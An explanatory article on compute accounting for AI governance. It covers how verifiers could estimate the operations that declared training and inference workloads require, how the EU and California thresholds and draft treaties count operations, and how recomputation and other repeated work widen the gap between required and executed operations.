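# Checking accelerator activity against declared uses: operation counts, recomputation and physical measurement

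## What is declared, what is observed and why the two are compared

In AI policy, compute accounting means estimating how much computation a data centre has done and, in the fuller sense, checking that the uses its owner reports explain the total. It is part of a young field that studies how a regulator or a rival state could confirm compliance with rules about large AI models. Several such rules, some in force and some only in draft treaties, depend on a count of arithmetic operations. An outsider cannot get that count by looking at a building or an electricity bill, and the party that knows it best may gain from misreporting it. The outsider therefore has to estimate both the computation that the reported uses require and the computation that the chips did, then check whether the two match.

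### Chips, operations and chip-hours

Accelerators are chips that carry out very many simple calculations in parallel, which is what AI models need. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, describes data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators.

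A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers that the chip holds in a binary form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. Almost everything in a neural network comes down to multiplying an input by a stored number (a weight), adding the product to a running total, and doing so again billions or trillions of times. The number of bits and their layout make up the numerical format. FP16 and FP8 are floating-point formats of sixteen and eight bits; INT8 holds whole numbers in eight bits. Shorter formats lose precision, but they need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, and a chip that supports both lengths can typically execute about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A chip's peak rate, the most operations per second it can execute, therefore means little until someone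 names the format. (Authors often write "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the amount, which invites mistakes.)

Data-centre owners usually bill in a cruder unit. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, whatever it executes.

A cluster of 10,000 chips in use for 90 days accumulates 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 2.16 × 10^7 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, it can execute at most 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, so the cluster's capacity over the period is about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone with access to the site can count the chip-hours, but the capacity also depends on the assumed number format. The same chips could reach about 1.6 × 10^26 operations if they ran an 8-bit format at twice the rate.

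Assumptions of this kind also affect published figures. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, running for 90 days at 34% of peak, to execute 10^26 operations. At a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, those chips would execute about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 of them would be enough for 10^26. The 60,000 figure implies a peak rate of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second.

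### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights. For a language model, the chips run a batch of text through the network, measure how far its predictions of each next token (a word or piece of a word) are from the actual token, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. A large run repeats these steps for months. Heim and colleagues distinguish this main run from earlier experiments, later enhancement on smaller datasets (such as fine-tuning), and deployment, when people use the model.

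Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and for language models it has two phases that use a chip very differently. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together. Each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens at once, so the arithmetic circuits stay busy. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and every new token requires another pass over the weights.

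In decode for a single user, each 16-bit weight is used for one multiplication and one addition per token. The weight takes up two bytes, so the chip performs one operation per byte read. If it reads 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory (an assumed but realistic figure), it performs about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, or about 0.3% of the peak rate in the example. Operators can raise this figure by serving many users in one batch, but how far they can raise it depends on the model and on how quickly users expect a reply.

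*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of peak performance that a chip attains at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload. Two customers can therefore use the same number of chip-hours to do amounts of arithmetic that differ by a factor of fifty or more.

### Who declares and who checks

Baker and colleagues wrote the fullest account so far of how such checking might work, in a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. They take two roles from computer security. The operator (their "Prover") runs the chips and tries to show that it has kept the rules. It may be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier checks whether the operator has kept the rules, and may be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier.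 The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states.

The operator declares which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. For the second part, Baker and colleagues want the declaration to include model weights, training and usage data, training code, and anything else the checks require, such as intermediate results. Because this material includes nearly all of an AI company's secrets, they want it to reach the verifier only through hardware that both sides trust and that releases little more than a verdict.

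An operator can break the rules in several ways. It can declare work it did not do, honestly declare forbidden work and hope that nobody notices, leave work on a known cluster out of its declaration, or own a cluster that nobody knows about. Compute accounting addresses undeclared work on known clusters. It relies on other methods to confirm the declarations first, because a false declaration does not account for the computation observed. A common proposal for confirming declarations is re-execution, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and compares the results.

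Hidden clusters are a separate and perhaps harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that the search for hidden capacity fails first as the facilities that matter get smaller. It cites an estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-class chips, and might fail below that. The example cluster is right at that limit. Its existence would probably be known, and the remaining question is what it did for 90 days.

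Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial cloud providers and read their privacy policies. They found that every provider has billing records showing which chips a customer had and for how long, and a customer can hardly falsify these. Providers also log power consumption and network traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally look at customers' code or data. An operator that owns its data centre has no independent provider to keep such records, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier install its own instruments, such as electricity meters on each server's power supply, and protect them with tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

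The declaration describes models, data and code, while the instruments record hours, watts and bytes. To compare the two, someone has to convert both into a common unit.

### The rules that count operations

Legislators chose operations as their measure because the number is available early and is linked to a model's capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that more training computation has tended to produce more capable models, that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and that third parties could in principle check it. They add that the link to capability has weakened because developers now get large gains from extra computation at inference and from other methods outside the main training run.

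The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, and its provider then takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still contains the original figure.

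California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Californian wording would also cover 8-bit integer (INT8) arithmetic, whereas the European text mentions only floating-point operations. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

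US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*), required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, ten times the peak of the example cluster.

Treaty proposals set lower thresholds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring from 10^22. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists caps suggested by other authors, which range from 10^21 to 10^25.

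Here is what these numbers mean for the example cluster if its chips ran at their full peak rate, which no real workload sustains:

| Rule | Operations | Time at peak rate | Share of 90-day capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 17 minutes | 0.01% |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues: prohibition | 10^24 | 28 hours | 1.3% |
| EU AI Act: presumption of high impact capabilities | 10^25 | 11.6 days | 13% |
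| California SB 53; former Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 116 days | 129% |

The laws now in force rely on self-reports. A provider in the EU calculates its own compute figure and must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes two permitted methods, one based on records of chip use and the other on the model's architecture. The trade-press article *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports an allowed error of 30%. In California, large developers must write and publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

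Erben and colleagues considered how a European regulator might test a provider's figure. The regulator could ask for estimates by both routes and compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the authors would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. They concede that a provider who falsifies the inputs to both estimates would pass. To catch that, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware. Cloud companies could supply some of the missing evidence, but it would be less convincing where the cloud company is also the AI developer.

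That may be tolerable for a domestic regulator that can demand documents and impose fines. Rival states that suspect each other of secret projects would want more, and most work on compute accounting in its fuller sense is intended for that situation.

### Two meanings of compute accounting

Heim and colleagues use the term for estimating how much computation one customer consumed on a given cluster. They start with the customer's "compute budget", which is the computing power of the rented chips multiplied by the rental time. A provider can calculate a theoretical budget from billing records, a peak rate and an assumed utilisation, or an empirical one from measurements such as how busy the chips were. Either figure is an upper limit on any single workload, because the customer may have split the budget among several. A customer whose whole budget is below 10^26 operations therefore cannot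 have completed a training run of that size with that provider.

Baker and colleagues mean something more demanding, as they explain in a note on terminology. Their verifier estimates the chips' total use and how much of it the verified declarations explain, then checks that the explained fraction is high. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same idea as bookkeeping. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last step "non-trivial" for most methods of identifying what a chip was doing.

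Under the second meaning, the operator has to declare everything the cluster runs, because any unexplained chip-hour could have gone to a forbidden run. This includes inference, experiments and any work unrelated to AI, even though the legal thresholds concern the training of a single model and none of this work counts towards another model's training total.

Errors also have different consequences in the two cases. Heim and colleagues want to know whether a customer could have exceeded a threshold, so a loose upper bound is enough. When a verifier matches totals, overestimating what the chips did makes an honest operator appear to have done work it cannot explain, while overestimating the computation required for the declared work can hide undeclared work.

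The lower a rule's compute threshold, the larger the fraction of chip-hours the verifier must explain. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations, at a plausible 40% of peak rate, would take about 690,000 chip-hours, or 3.2% of the example cluster's total. To rule out such a run from chip-hours alone, the verifier would have to account for nearly 97% of them. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, about 68% would be enough. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of chips over several months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not be able to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

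Suppose the verified declarations for the example cluster come to 3.1 × 10^25 required operations, and this work kept all 10,000 chips in use for the full 90 days. The operator has then accounted for every chip-hour but only 40% of the operations the cluster could have performed. The remaining 4.7 × 10^25 operations would be enough for more than four training runs at the EU threshold. Some of them never took place because the arithmetic circuits stood idle while data moved, and others were operations that the chips repeated during the declared work. The verifier has to find out how much capacity that leaves for undeclared work.

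## Counting the operations a declared workload requires

A verifier can calculate how much arithmetic a declared workload requires from the design of the model and the amount of data it processed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) defines the model operations of a training step as the floating-point operations that one forward and one backward pass need, regardless of implementation and hardware. The forward pass makes the predictions, and the backward pass traces the error back to the weights. Hardware operations, the ones the chips execute, usually outnumber model operations because software repeats some of the work.

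### From one matrix product to a training run

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by a matrix of k rows and n columns gives a matrix with m × n entries. Each entry takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the whole product takes about 2mkn operations.

In each layer, the m rows are tokens and the k × n table holds the weights, so the layer needs 2kn operations per token, or two per weight. A forward pass through all the layers therefore takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, almost all of which are weights.

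The backward pass needs two further products of the same size in each layer. One gives the effect of the layer's inputs on the error, which the chip uses to continue to the previous layer. The other gives the effect of the layer's weights, which the chip uses to adjust them. Together they take about 4N operations per token. With the forward pass's 2N, training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If the developer keeps some weights fixed during fine-tuning, the chip can skip the second product for those weights, and Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each of them instead of six.

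The largest item in the example cluster's declaration is the training of a model with 280 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.52 × 10^25 operations

This one run is about two and a half times the EU threshold. The remaining 5.8 × 10^24 of the declared 3.1 × 10^25 operations come from inference and smaller jobs. Inference takes only about 2N operations per token because it has no backward pass, so 5.8 × 10^24 operations would be enough to process about 10 trillion tokens with the same model.

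### When attention matters

The 6ND formula covers only multiplications that involve weights. Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, also multiply the tokens' internal representations by one another. This step, called attention, lets earlier words affect how the model handles later ones. The number of operations it requires per token grows with the length of the text.

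Korthikanti and colleagues give the full count. For B sequences of s tokens each, and a model that represents each token by h numbers (its hidden size), the forward pass through one layer takes 24Bsh² operations for the weights and 4Bs²h for attention. The backward pass doubles both. For L layers and a vocabulary of v tokens, one training step takes

72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL) operations.

A standard model of this kind has about 12Lh² parameters and the step processes Bs tokens, so the part before the bracket is again 6ND. The term v/12hL comes from scoring every word in the vocabulary at the end and is usually well below 1% in a large model. The term s/6h is the number of operations for attention relative to the number for the weights.

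A model with 87 layers and a hidden size of 16,384 would have about 280 billion parameters. For the example run, the attention term then has these effects:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Attention relative to 6ND | Total for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2% | 2.57 × 10^25 |
| 8,192 | 8% | 2.73 × 10^25 |
| 32,768 | 33% | 3.36 × 10^25 |
| 131,072 | 133% | 5.88 × 10^25 |

The formula counts every pair of tokens, but a model that predicts the next token uses only the pairs that link a token to earlier ones, about half of the total, and efficient software skips most of the others. An analyst could instead count only the pairs the model uses, which would halve the percentages in the table and give 4.2 × 10^25 operations for the longest sequences.

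Developers do most of their training on shorter sequences. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and, for about 5% of its training, on sequences of 131,000. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would switch to the detailed count if training moved mainly to sequences above 100,000 tokens. Based on the table, switching earlier seems better, at least where a verifier has to match totals.

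The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models also allow the simple formula, but their test for when attention is negligible looks wrong. A footnote requires the number of parameters to be significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. At 131,072 tokens, the example model would pass easily (280 billion parameters against about 11,000), although attention would add between 67% and 133% to the count. The test should compare the sequence length with the hidden size instead.

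### Models that do not use every weight once

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. N must therefore count only the active parameters, those that a token passes through. If the example model had 280 billion parameters but used only 30 billion for each token, its training would take 2.7 × 10^24 operations. A declaration based on the total would overstate the requirement by a factor of about nine, and the verifier would accept more than 2 × 10^25 operations that the training did not need.

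By contrast, 6ND would be far too low for convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. These networks apply the same weights at many positions in an image, so Erben and colleagues warn that their operation count depends on the size of the image as well as the number of parameters.

### Three ways to get the count

The easiest method is to analyse the architecture on paper. The verifier needs the layer dimensions, the number of active parameters, and the number of tokens and sequence lengths in each phase of training, but doesn't need access to the weights or hardware. Developers may still regard these few numbers as trade secrets. The usual mistakes are using the wrong parameter count (N) and omitting the attention term. The analysis also leaves out minor steps such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, but these account for very little of the total.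 A greater risk is that the description does not match the program that ran, which the verifier has to check separately.

Software can count the operations automatically. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks, includes a tool called *FlopCounterMode* that intercepts each operation a program calls, reads the shapes of the tables involved and applies a formula such as 2mkn. The verifier needs the model code and inputs of the right size. Because the formulas use only shapes, the verifier could in principle run a dense model with random weights and meaningless text, so the operator would not have to reveal its trained weights or data.

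However, the tool counts an operation without a formula as zero unless PyTorch can break it down into operations that have one. Developers of large models often write their own routines for the most computationally intensive steps, so the total can omit the steps that matter most to a verifier. The tool can also overcount repeated operations, because it counts a calculation each time the program calls for it. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for large training runs, includes a profiler that covers only the forward pass, so the user has to add an assumed figure for the backward pass.

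The verifier can also rerun a sample of the training steps on real chips, read the chips' counters and multiply the count per step by the number of steps. This captures custom routines that a software tool would miss, but it requires the most access, about the same as re-execution: code, intermediate weights, data and matching hardware. The counters record hardware operations, so the verifier would have to subtract repeated operations to get model operations. The sample must also include steps from every phase of the run. In the Llama case, a verifier who sampled only steps with 8,000-token sequences would miss the compute-intensive 5%.

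A sensible verifier would calculate the total on paper, then run the software on one step from each phase. For a standard dense model, the two results should agree within a few percent, and a larger gap would be a reason to look at the code.

### What counts as one operation

Two honest analysts can report different operation counts for the same run because they use different units. Chips usually execute a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, a fused multiply–add. The 6ND formula counts this as two operations, while fvcore, a library from Meta's AI researchers, counts it as one. The fvcore documentation warns that "Flop is not a well-defined concept." Under fvcore's convention, the example run needs 1.26 × 10^25 operations instead of 2.52 × 10^25. The verifier can use either number as long as the chips' peak rate is in the same unit. Manufacturers normally state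 that rate with two operations per multiply–add.

Structured sparsity creates a similar factor of two. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and manufacturers often advertise a peak rate that assumes this pattern. Erben and colleagues would count only operations with non-zero weights. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to count multiplications by zero too, because the hardware carries them out. The two counts differ only when the chip multiplies by the zeros instead of skipping them.

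The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision, so an 8-bit floating-point multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. Only California's law mentions integer operations. A developer that switched from FP8 to INT8 would therefore keep the same total under California's law, but might have a lower one under a literal reading of the European text. A verifier who wants to account for all of the chips' activity has to count integer operations too.

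Erben and colleagues also recommend equal counting, but they make an exception for BitNet, a design that stores weights in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest that its training formula might fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They get this number by dividing 6 by 38.3, the ratio of a conventional model's energy use to BitNet's for an addition and a multiplication. But this ratio measures energy, and a chip that does one addition instead of a multiplication and an addition still does half as many operations, not one thirty-eighth. For the example, their formula would give 6.7 × 10^23 operations, below even the 10^24 at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

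### Which stages of development count

A legal threshold applies to one model, so applying it requires deciding which computation counts toward that model. The main proposals differ most on synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. The European Commission counts the forward passes that produced such data unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded output, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the generation of any synthetic data that could be used to train other models, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

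If the example operator used an earlier 280-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and kept one trillion of them for the training run, generating all 10 trillion would take about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would put the new model's total at 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and Erben and colleagues at 2.52 × 10^25.

Reinforcement learning makes the choice more important. In this kind of training, the model produces many attempts at a task (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every generated token, the total is 8N per token. If the developer trains on only one in ten, the total rises to 26N per token used for training, and the standard formula counts less than a quarter of it.

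The difference was large for AlphaGo Zero, an older system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move but only about 10^11 to train on it. They count both because the games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model. The European Commission does not name rollouts, but its general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which should include rollouts. The Commission excludes the training of separate scoring models.

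The sources disagree more sharply about whether to count failed runs and experiments. Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches of development because they regard these as general research. The Commission excludes work whose only contribution was what people learned from it. Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's computation, including the training of versions the developer rejected. A developer that trained three models like the one in the example and released the best would report 7.6 × 10^25 operations under Casper and colleagues' rule and a third of that under Erben and colleagues' rule.

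Casper and colleagues worry that developers could shift costs into any exempt category. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training a stronger "teacher" model whose outputs had improved DeepSeek-V3, and the Commission's list exempts this kind of cost. The case for exemptions is mostly practical, because it is hard to say how much of a teacher's training to attribute to each of its students, and a developer cannot easily separate one project's research from the next.

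Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a verifier who matches totals, because the operator has to declare failed runs and discarded text anyway. The stage rules then only determine how to label each entry.

### How official guidance tells providers to estimate

Of the two routes that the European Commission allows, the architecture-based one multiplies the number of passes by the operations in a pass, or uses 6ND where that is close enough. The hardware-based route uses

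C = N × L × H × U,

where N is now the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate and U the average utilisation. If the example run occupied all 10,000 chips for 73 days at 40% utilisation, this formula would also give about 2.52 × 10^25.

Utilisation is the weak point of a hardware-based estimate. The Commission assumes 50% in both of its hardware-based examples, while Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. A provider that assumed 50% for the example run would report 3.15 × 10^25 operations, which is 6.3 × 10^24 too many. That would still be within the Commission's 30% margin, which applies to the reported figure and relies on the provider's best judgement. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will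 base its enforcement on them.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both results and take their geometric mean. Across 23 models with enough public information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that gap, the mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate (their annex says harmonic mean, but the two means would differ by only about 1%). Averaging doesn't necessarily make the reported number more accurate. If the architecture-based count is right and the utilisation figure is wrong, the mean is less accurate than the count alone. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total.

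Such tolerances are reasonable for deciding whether a model is above or below 10^25, but too wide for matching totals under a strict treaty. Thirty percent of the example run is 7.6 × 10^24 operations, enough for seven training runs at the draft treaty's prohibition level. Casper and colleagues also accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but they want an itemised report that an auditor can check, with every estimate and exemption justified. They would exempt open resources that others provide for free and work done only to reduce risks to society, and they propose separate thresholds for cost and computation and regular updates to the rules. A treaty verifier could also use itemised reports, recalculating the largest entries independently.

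Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based approach for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about the model. But a verifier looking for undeclared work has to calculate the operations a declared run requires from the model's architecture and the data. The hardware-based approach starts from the chip-hours and utilisation that the declaration is supposed to explain, so its estimate for the declared run could include undeclared work on the same chips.

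## Recomputation and other work executed beyond the required operations

A training run that requires 2.52 × 10^25 operations can make the chips execute 3.36 × 10^25, even if the operator is honest and the count is right. This usually happens because there isn't enough memory to keep all the intermediate results, so developers let the chips calculate many of them twice.

### Why training runs out of memory

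In the forward pass, each layer receives a table of numbers from the layer before it, with one row per token, and passes on a new table. These intermediate results are called activations. In inference, the chips can discard most of them as soon as the next layer has used them. In training, the chips need them again, because the backward pass works out how to adjust a layer's weights by multiplying the error signal at the layer's output by the input the layer received in the forward pass. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the chips have to keep the first layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer.

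Korthikanti and colleagues add up the bytes. For b sequences of s tokens, with 16-bit numbers, hidden size h and a attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), one layer has to keep

sbh × (34 + 5as/h) bytes.

The second term comes from the tables that attention builds, which have an entry for every pair of tokens. If the example model has 128 heads and trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens, one sequence produces 13 GB of activations per layer and 1.13 TB over all 87 layers. The Nvidia A100 chips in the experiments had 80 GB each, and the weights take up some of that.

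Splitting the model among chips saves less memory than one might expect. Dividing every layer among eight chips brings each chip's share down to about 142 GB. Developers can also give different layers to different groups of chips. But to avoid sitting idle, the first group has to start new sequences while earlier ones are still passing through the other groups, and it must keep the activations of every sequence it has started. Korthikanti and colleagues show that the first group therefore needs the same amount of memory however many groups there are.

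### Full recomputation

The simplest remedy is to keep only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer's forward calculation again from the stored input, uses the regenerated activations to calculate the adjustments, and then discards them and moves on to the previous layer. Developers also call this gradient checkpointing or activation checkpointing. (Confusingly, a checkpoint can also mean a saved copy of the model's weights.)

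Over the whole network, this adds one forward pass, or 2ND operations for N parameters and D tokens:

(2ND + 4ND + 2ND) / 6ND = 8/6 = 4/3

The chips repeat the attention operations in the same proportion, so the ratio is also about 4/3 for long sequences. For the example run, recomputation adds 8.4 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 3.36 × 10^25.

If operators recompute only a fraction f of the layers, the ratio is 1 + f/3. The ratio can also differ between chips in the same run. Korthikanti and colleagues describe a scheme that keeps all activations for as many sequences as memory allows and recomputes activations for the rest. They observe that many later pipeline stages then need no recomputation.

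The extra time is not exactly proportional to the extra operations. In their test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation increased the combined time for the forward and backward passes from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, or 39% instead of the expected 33%. They attribute the difference to the ordinary backward pass, which was faster than expected because the chips exchanged data while they calculated.

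Recomputation produces the same numbers as the first calculation, apart from possible rounding differences, so the verifier can't tell from the finished weights whether the operator used it and has to look at the training code and its memory settings. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators may have to submit two versions of their code, one that is easy for the verifier to check and one that runs at the original speed. Only the second version would reliably show how much work the chips repeated.

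### Selective recomputation

Full recomputation repeats cheap and expensive steps alike. Korthikanti and colleagues noticed that the pairwise attention tables take up most of the memory but need few operations to rebuild. Their alternative, selective recomputation, discards only those tables. For the example model, with one sequence at a time and eight chips to a layer, the options compare as follows:

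| What the chips keep | Activation memory per chip | Operations added to the run |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 142 GB | None |
| All except the pairwise attention tables | 25 GB | 3.5 × 10^23 (1.4%) |
| Only the input to each layer | 12 GB | 8.4 × 10^24 (33%) |

The 1.4% differs from the paper's own formula, in which Korthikanti and colleagues give the ratio of hardware to model operations as about 1 + s/6h, or 1.04 here. But they describe the chips as repeating only the two forward products of attention, which take 4Bs²h operations per layer for a batch of B sequences. Dividing this by the 72Bsh² operations for the weights gives s/18h, so the ratio should be about 1.014. The printed formula appears to triple the added term, as if the chips also repeated attention's backward pass. For the example run, the difference is 7 × 10^23 operations, not far below the 10^24 at which the draft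 treaty of Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run.

Newer attention software has also changed the formula's assumptions. Programs such as FlashAttention compute the pairwise table in small blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory. They never store the whole table, so they recalculate it block by block in the backward pass. They repeat only one of the two products (the comparison of tokens, but not the weighted sum that follows), so the added work falls to about s/36h, or 0.7% in the example. Skipping the pairs that the model does not use lowers this further to about 0.35%.

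These programs recalculate mainly because rebuilding the table is faster than fetching a stored copy. Baker and colleagues refer to this when they attribute recomputation to limits on memory bandwidth, while Korthikanti and colleagues were concerned with memory capacity. A developer who has switched off recomputation in the training settings may still be using software that does a little of it, so a declaration of "no recomputation" could be honest but slightly wrong.

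### Two measures of utilisation

Korthikanti and colleagues take two measures from the 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model:

MFU = model operations / (number of chips × seconds × peak rate)

HFU = hardware operations / (number of chips × seconds × peak rate)

Averaged over the example cluster's full 90 days, the training run with full recomputation has a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 32% and a hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) of 43%. If the run had the cluster to itself for 73 days, the figures for those days would be 40% and 53%. A utilisation figure is therefore ambiguous unless the period is also given.

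Repeated forward passes account for a little less than a fifth of the capacity that the example operator's declaration left unexplained (8.4 × 10^24 of 4.7 × 10^25 operations).

With selective recomputation, Korthikanti and colleagues reported these pairs:

| Model size (parameters) | MFU | HFU |
|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| 175 billion | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| 530 billion | 56.0% | 57.0% |
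| 1 trillion | 56.3% | 57.0% |

The HFU column follows the printed formula and is therefore slightly too high. For the smallest model, it should be about 42.2%.

The larger test, which trained the 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 chips, is more useful to a verifier. MFU was 54.2% with selective recomputation and 42.1% with full recomputation. Multiplying the lower figure by 4/3 gives an HFU of about 56% for full recomputation, compared with about 55% for selective recomputation. The chips executed operations at nearly the same rate in both runs, so a verifier who knew only that rate could not tell the runs apart, even though the one with selective recomputation made 29% more progress per hour.

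These measurements are from 2022, on chips that are now old. Baker and colleagues write that developers commonly reach an MFU of around 50% in training, which is within the MFU range that Erben and colleagues give. A verifier can't work out HFU from either figure without knowing the developer's memory settings.

*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practitioner's guide, states that HFU can never be lower than MFU, which is true if the analyst counts only operations that the chips have to do. But efficient software skips about half of the token pairs that the standard attention formula counts. If the example run used sequences of 131,072 tokens, the formula would give 5.88 × 10^25 model operations, while chips that skip the unused pairs would execute about 4.5 × 10^25, including the small amount of recomputation inside the attention software. The apparent ratio of hardware to model operations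 would be 0.76. A verifier who obtains a ratio below one should first check how the analyst counted attention.

### Discarded tokens, lost caches and restarts

Chips do other work that a simple count of model operations misses. Some of it, such as recomputation, repeats an earlier calculation. Some is new but contributes nothing to the result, and some looks wasted although the declared result depends on it.

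Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small model guess the next few tokens and a large model check all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, corrects that one and discards the rest. Suppose the small model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts two. The large model has processed five positions (the last token of the existing text and the four guesses) and produced three tokens, two accepted and one corrected. It has executed 10N operations where ordinary decoding would have needed 6N, a ratio of 1.67, not counting the small model's operations. The work on the discarded guesses is wasted, but operators accept this because ordinary decoding leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly idle.

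The guide to FLOP counting lists speculative decoding among the reasons for a wide gap between HFU and MFU in training. Ordinary training doesn't use speculative decoding because the training text already exists, but it could contribute to the gap in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts.

While a model generates text, the chip caches some results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. If memory fills up, the server may delete the cache of a user who has paused, and it then has to repeat the work when the user returns. In a conversation of ten turns that each add 2,000 tokens, the model processes 20,000 tokens if the cache stays intact. If the server loses the cache after every turn, the model processes 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 110,000, or 5.5 times as many.

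A chat program often sends the whole conversation to the server with every request, so in the same example a log of requests would show about 110,000 tokens even if the cache survived and the chips processed only 20,000. A verifier who calculated the required operations from that log would make the opposite error, crediting the operator with more than five times the work it did.

Padding is the simplest case. Chips process several sequences together as a rectangular table, and software may extend the shorter ones with dummy tokens to match the longest. Four sequences of 1,000, 500, 300 and 200 tokens contain 2,000 tokens, but the padded table has 4,000 entries, so half of the arithmetic on the weights is wasted. Developers of large models can mostly avoid this by joining short texts end to end, so heavy padding in an expensive training run would be surprising.

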